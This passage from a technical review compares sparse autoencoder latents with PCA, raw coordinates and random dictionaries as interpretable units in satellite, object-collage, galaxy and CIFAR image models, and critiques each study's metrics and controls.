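Much of this lead comes from counting the same unit for several classes. Sixty-four coordinates can cover 151 classes only if many of them match several classes each. Benson and colleagues point out that crediting each unit with only its best class would cap the dense bases at 64 classes and give the SAEs an advantage. Starting from units rather than words could therefore reverse the ranking.

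The score also favors dense units over sparse ones. If a latent is zero on most pixels, its AUC can't exceed ½ + p/2, where p is the share of the class on which it is active, so it has to be active on at least 20% of the class to reach 0.60. A latent that is active on 15% of a class and nowhere else has perfect precision but an AUC of only 0.575, so it doesn't count. A coordinate with normally distributed values reaches 0.60 if its average on the class is just 0.36 standard deviations higher than elsewhere. For a class that covers 1% of all pixels, about 2.4% of such a coordinate's top pixels would belong to the class.

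The ranking of these two units would reverse under AUPRC, with the latent scoring about 0.16 and the coordinate less than 0.02. A recount with AUPRC might therefore favour the SAEs, though nobody seems to have done one.

Weak matches don't explain the whole lead. When the threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.65, the raw coordinates lost four classes and PCA lost ten, while each SAE lost at least 20. Some of the dense units are fairly good detectors, at least by this measure.

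The classes also overlap. Most of the land-cover maps have their own class for water, trees or cropland, so one good water detector could add half a dozen classes to the count. Merging synonymous classes before counting would give a better estimate of the number of distinct concepts.

The two controls show that little of the SAEs' coverage depends on training. An untrained dictionary of 1,024 random directions, with only the 16 highest values kept for each pixel, covered 120 classes. This was more than the ReLU SAE covered and 86% as many as the trained BatchTopK SAE, though the share falls to 76% at the higher threshold. Korznikov and colleagues gave no scores for their vision experiment, so this is a useful measurement of how much a large random dictionary can match. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the BatchTopK SAE's lead of 11 classes over the frozen-decoder control could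 partly be luck.

The comparison lacks a control that applies a random rotation to each embedding. Neither embedding is the direct output of a ReLU, so there is no strong reason to expect the raw coordinates to be special. PCA, a rotation of the same space, covered almost exactly as many classes as the raw coordinates, so a random rotation might too.

### How many concepts each unit matches

Benson and colleagues measured specificity by sorting the map classes into 20 broad groups, such as "water", "cropland" and "built-up", and counting the groups that each unit matched at the 0.65 threshold. On AlphaEarth, the median raw coordinate matched 12 groups and the median principal component matched nine. Of the Matryoshka SAE latents that beat chance on at least one class, 80% matched no group and 8% matched exactly one.

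The 88% includes latents that match no group, and the lack of a match isn't evidence that a latent represents a narrow concept. The share of matching units that match only one group is a better measure of specificity. The table gives estimates of this share based on the published percentages, including those for two other satellite-image models, OlmoEarth and MMEarth, whose embeddings have 768 and 320 dimensions respectively.

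| Model and basis | Units that match any group | Share of these that match exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth, Matryoshka SAE | 136 | about 40% |
| AlphaEarth, frozen decoder | 234 | about 55% |
| OlmoEarth, raw coordinates | 767 | about 1% |
| OlmoEarth, PCA | 698 | about 28% |
| OlmoEarth, BatchTopK SAE | 609 | about 60% |
| OlmoEarth, frozen decoder | 995 | about 65% |
| MMEarth, raw coordinates | 320 | under 2% |
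| MMEarth, PCA | 306 | about 12% |
| MMEarth, BatchTopK SAE | 265 | about 75% |
| MMEarth, frozen decoder | 473 | about 85% |

The SAE latents are clearly more selective than the principal components, which are more selective than the raw coordinates. But the SAE with a frozen decoder of random directions is at least as selective as the trained SAEs. Benson and colleagues conclude that sparsity produces the selectivity, because a unit that is zero on most pixels can rarely pass the threshold for several groups. On this evidence, learning the dictionary doesn't explain why SAE latents are more selective than principal components.

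The latents were more selective than the raw coordinates but detected their groups less well. For 13 of the groups, Benson and colleagues chose the matching latent and the matching raw coordinate with the fewest other matches. The chosen latents matched only their own group, while the chosen coordinates matched a median of eight groups. However, the coordinates separated their own group better, with an average AUC of 0.84 against 0.75 for the latents.

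### Smaller regions and narrower concepts

Benson and colleagues also measured how fine-grained each unit is on a map by its correlation length, the distance at which the correlation between two pixels' values falls to 1/e, or about 0.37. On AlphaEarth, the median correlation length was 1,240 km for raw coordinates, 200 to 270 km for the components of PCA, ICA and NMF, and 20 to 33 km for SAE latents. Variation within a single 640-metre patch accounted for 23% to 32% of the variance of BatchTopK and Matryoshka latents, compared with 9% for raw coordinates.

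The long distances may help explain why the raw coordinates covered so many classes. Soils and vegetation differ between continents, so a coordinate that mainly tracks location will partly separate many of them.

A short correlation length has at least two possible causes. A latent may respond to something small, such as a road or a field. Or it may respond only at one end of a pattern that changes gradually across the world, which gives the latent a sharp boundary that the pattern lacks. In the second case, the latent covers a smaller region than the pattern but doesn't represent a different concept.

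The largest latents seem to be of the second kind. In the Matryoshka SAE, six latents accounted for 40% of the squared activations. Benson and colleagues compared the top six principal components with all 1,024 decoder directions. For five of the components, the closest direction belonged to one of these six latents, with a cosine similarity between 0.51 and 0.79. The closest of 1,024 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.41. For the top three components, the latent's activation also correlated with the component's value, at 0.69 to 0.83. Since activations can't be negative, each latent covers only one end of a component.

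Labelling the strongest latents and the leading poles would therefore probably produce similar lists of concepts. Any concepts that only the SAE recovers are more likely to appear in its weaker latents.

The same study shows how much of an SAE's advantage over PCA in reconstruction comes from choosing different units for different inputs. On AlphaEarth, the first 16 principal components explained 70% of the variance, and a BatchTopK SAE with about 16 active latents explained 97%. Keeping each pixel's 16 largest PCA coefficients, instead of using the same 16 components for every pixel, explained 88% and closed about two thirds of the gap. On Tessera, the same change closed half of the gap.

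Benson and colleagues also looked for latents that divide a broad class into narrower ones. They hand-picked three that respond mainly to woody vegetation. Among the 2,000 patches that most activated each latent, 80% of the first latent's patches were in a tropical rainforest climate, 39% of the second's were in a hot semi-arid climate, and 91% of the third's were in subarctic or continental climates.

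The latents that seem to represent rainforest, dry savanna and northern forest may distinguish kinds of forest or just places where forest grows, much as a latent that matches "surfboard" may respond to waves. Climate varies smoothly across the map, so any compact region has a fairly uniform climate. When the researchers divided forest patches into random compact regions of the same size, those regions matched the climate and vegetation maps about as well as the latents did.

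### Separating known objects

Maps have noisy labels and overlapping classes. In the paper that introduced the archetypal SAE, Fel and colleagues instead built a test with known answers. They used an image generator to make twelve sets of objects, such as gems, birds and watches, with 9 to 20 different objects in each set. Each test image was a collage of four objects from one set, which a vision model turned into a single activation. Each method then learned as many directions as the set had objects, so no method gained from having more units to choose from.

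The score for object j is the accuracy of the best unit at its best threshold:

accuracy(j) = max over i and λ of P[(zᵢ > λ) = yⱼ]

Here zᵢ is the value of unit i, and yⱼ records whether the object is in the collage. The table gives averages over all twelve sets.

| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet50 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| PCA | 0.798 | 0.829 | 0.806 | 0.808 |
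| ICA | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.824 | 0.827 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.842 |
| SAE with sparsity penalty | 0.805 | 0.817 | 0.813 | 0.822 |
| TopK SAE | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.801 | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.805 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.959 |

Ordinary SAEs did about as well as PCA. The TopK SAE scored 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points higher than PCA on three of the models and 1.4 points lower on ResNet50. Only the archetypal SAEs did much better than PCA.

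An accuracy of 0.80 is weak, because always answering "absent" can score about as high. If all c objects in a set are equally common, each appears in 4/c of the collages. Always answering "absent" is then right for 56% of the images in a set of nine objects and for 80% in a set of 20. Any unit can match this with a high enough threshold, so it is effectively the lowest possible score. The weakest results in each set suggest that this floor averages about 0.75. PCA covers roughly 20% to 30% of the distance from that floor to a perfect score, the TopK SAE 25% to 30%, and the archetypal SAE 80% to 85%.

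K-means scores close to the floor because it assigns each collage to one cluster, so it can signal only one of the four objects.

The test is also close to a worst case for PCA. If the objects are equally common and their directions are perpendicular and equally long, PCA does not favor axes that line up with them, as in the three-concept example at the start. The score counts only zᵢ > λ, so PCA also gets no credit for an object at a component's negative pole.

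These conditions should favour sparse dictionaries, so it is more surprising that the ordinary SAEs did not pull ahead. They may have had too little data, since each SAE learned from only 2,000 images, whereas SAEs for real layers train on millions of activations. The archetypal SAE is less likely to learn wrong directions because its directions have to be averages of real activations. If lack of data is the cause, the ordinary SAEs might catch up with more training images.

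This test measures both how many concepts are recovered and how specific the units are, because the objects in a set are variations on one kind of thing and a unit for "gem" couldn't tell them apart. It shows that a sparse dictionary can beat PCA by a wide margin at equal size, but that sparsity alone doesn't guarantee this. However, the collages don't mix broad and narrow concepts or include rare objects, which are two of the main difficulties in photographs.

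The paper's other test, which compares atoms with a classifier's class directions, does vary dictionary size. Larger TopK dictionaries scored higher on the vision transformer. If the layer has 768 dimensions, the best of 512 random directions would score about 0.11 and the best of 32,000 about 0.15. Choosing the best match from many directions therefore accounts for nearly all of the smallest dictionary's score and about half of the largest one's. On ResNet50, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.62 at both sizes, so its result doesn't depend on having more atoms. Fel and colleagues didn't include PCA in this test.

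They also give examples of very specific concepts from an archetypal SAE with 16,000 latents on DINOv2. One latent responds to the shadows of dogs, one to barbers but not their customers, and one to the edges of petals. No component in an ordinary PCA is likely to be so narrow, but the researchers selected these examples and didn't search the components for similarly specific concepts.

### Galaxy images

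Galaxy Zoo volunteers have labelled large numbers of galaxy images by answering a series of questions about each one, such as whether the galaxy looks smooth or has features like a disk. Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, used these labels to compare PCA with a Matryoshka SAE on images from the Euclid space telescope. They tested Zoobot, which was trained to predict Galaxy Zoo labels, and a masked autoencoder, which was trained without labels to fill in hidden parts of images.

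For each unit, they computed its rank correlation with every Galaxy Zoo label and kept the largest absolute value. They then averaged these values over the top five or top 64 units, ranking components by variance and latents by how often they were active.

| Units | Zoobot, top 5 | Zoobot, top 64 | Masked autoencoder, top 5 | Masked autoencoder, top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
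| SAE | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

On Zoobot, PCA's top five units did better than the SAE's. The first PCA component, which separates smooth galaxies from those with disks or other features, had a correlation of about 0.87. The other 59 units, however, averaged about 0.14 for PCA and 0.29 for the SAE. On the masked autoencoder, the SAE did better in both the top five and the remaining units.

Wu and Walmsley conclude that SAE features align better with the labels than principal components do. This holds for these averages, but they don't measure how many labels a basis recovers. Sixty-four latents that all tracked the same label would score very well. This matters especially for the masked autoencoder, because most of its strongly aligned labels concern image defects, such as saturated stars.

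PCA is also at a disadvantage because its components are uncorrelated, so for any one label the squares of their ordinary correlations can add up to at most 1. If one component has a correlation of 0.87 with "smooth", the squares of all the others can add up to only 0.24. Latents have no such limit, and several can correlate strongly with the same label. The limit holds only roughly for rank correlations, but it means that a high average can reflect several latents matching the same label. Counting the distinct labels that have at least one well-matched unit would avoid this.

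The comparison also needs a stronger control. Wu and Walmsley estimate that random features would score 0.041 on Zoobot and 0.007 on the masked autoencoder. They seem to have used base-10 logarithms in a formula that calls for natural logarithms, which would give 0.062 and 0.011, but the difference is small compared with the scores in the table. A larger problem is that the formula assumes the features are unrelated to the images. Random directions in either embedding would carry some information about the galaxies and would probably score higher.

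Wu and Walmsley also looked for concepts that Galaxy Zoo lacks, and among the SAE latents they found dust lanes in edge-on disk galaxies and elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. They describe the later principal components as noise and report that components become unidentifiable after about the 30th. But a low correlation with the labels is ambiguous in both bases, as they acknowledge for latents. Showing people the top images from both bases without saying which basis each came from would be a fairer way to look for new concepts.

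This study is therefore some evidence that, excluding the leading principal components, an SAE has more units recognisably linked to human categories than PCA does. It doesn't show that the SAE recovers more categories or narrower ones.

### Similar top images

In an earlier comparison that needed no labels, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested several bases on an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged each of the layer's 256 channels over positions. For each unit, they took the five images that activated it most and computed the average similarity between them using LPIPS, which compares images through the layers of another network.

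K-means did best, with an average score of −0.0159, where higher is better and the units are arbitrary. The best SAE averaged −0.0188, which was better than the neurons. The study shows PCA's results only in a plot, where they are below K-means, so it gives no precise comparison of PCA with the SAE.

K-means has a natural advantage on this score because it groups images whose activations are similar overall, whereas a neuron's top images need to agree on only one of the 256 coordinates. The score also doesn't account for repeated concepts. K-means scored about the same with 128, 256 and 512 clusters, but we can't tell from this whether the extra clusters added new concepts or divided the old ones.

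To check the score against human judgement, Klindt and colleagues used existing data in which people had picked the image that fits a unit's top images. LPIPS predicted these choices moderately well in early layers, with an AUC of up to 0.71, but less well in later ones, so they limited the comparison to an early layer. K-means directions beat neurons most clearly on matching colours, and by less on matching object classes. They also beat neurons in an untrained network, so part of the advantage comes from the images or the architecture rather than from what the model learned.

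In another experiment, they put the values of two neurons on the same scale and added them. For most pairs, the sum's top images were less similar to each other than those of the better neuron, but for a good fraction they were more similar. The neurons hardest to interpret gained the most. This fits the idea that some concepts lie between neuron axes, although a search through all 32,640 pairs will also produce some pairs that score well by luck.

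Colin and colleagues tested recognisability with people rather than a similarity score. Their 481 participants gave 16,835 responses about units from ResNet50 and VGG16, an older convolutional network. Participants recognised the pattern behind a dictionary direction more reliably than that behind a neuron, especially in deep layers. The researchers also ran a version of the task designed to keep participants from relying on the type of object in the images.

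Their dictionary came from NMF, however, so the result may not extend to SAEs, and they didn't test PCA. Dey and colleagues' study of AlexNet compared principal components with neurons but didn't include a sparse dictionary. Both studies found neurons harder to interpret than the directions they were compared with, but the tasks were too different to show whether people would find sparse directions or principal components easier.
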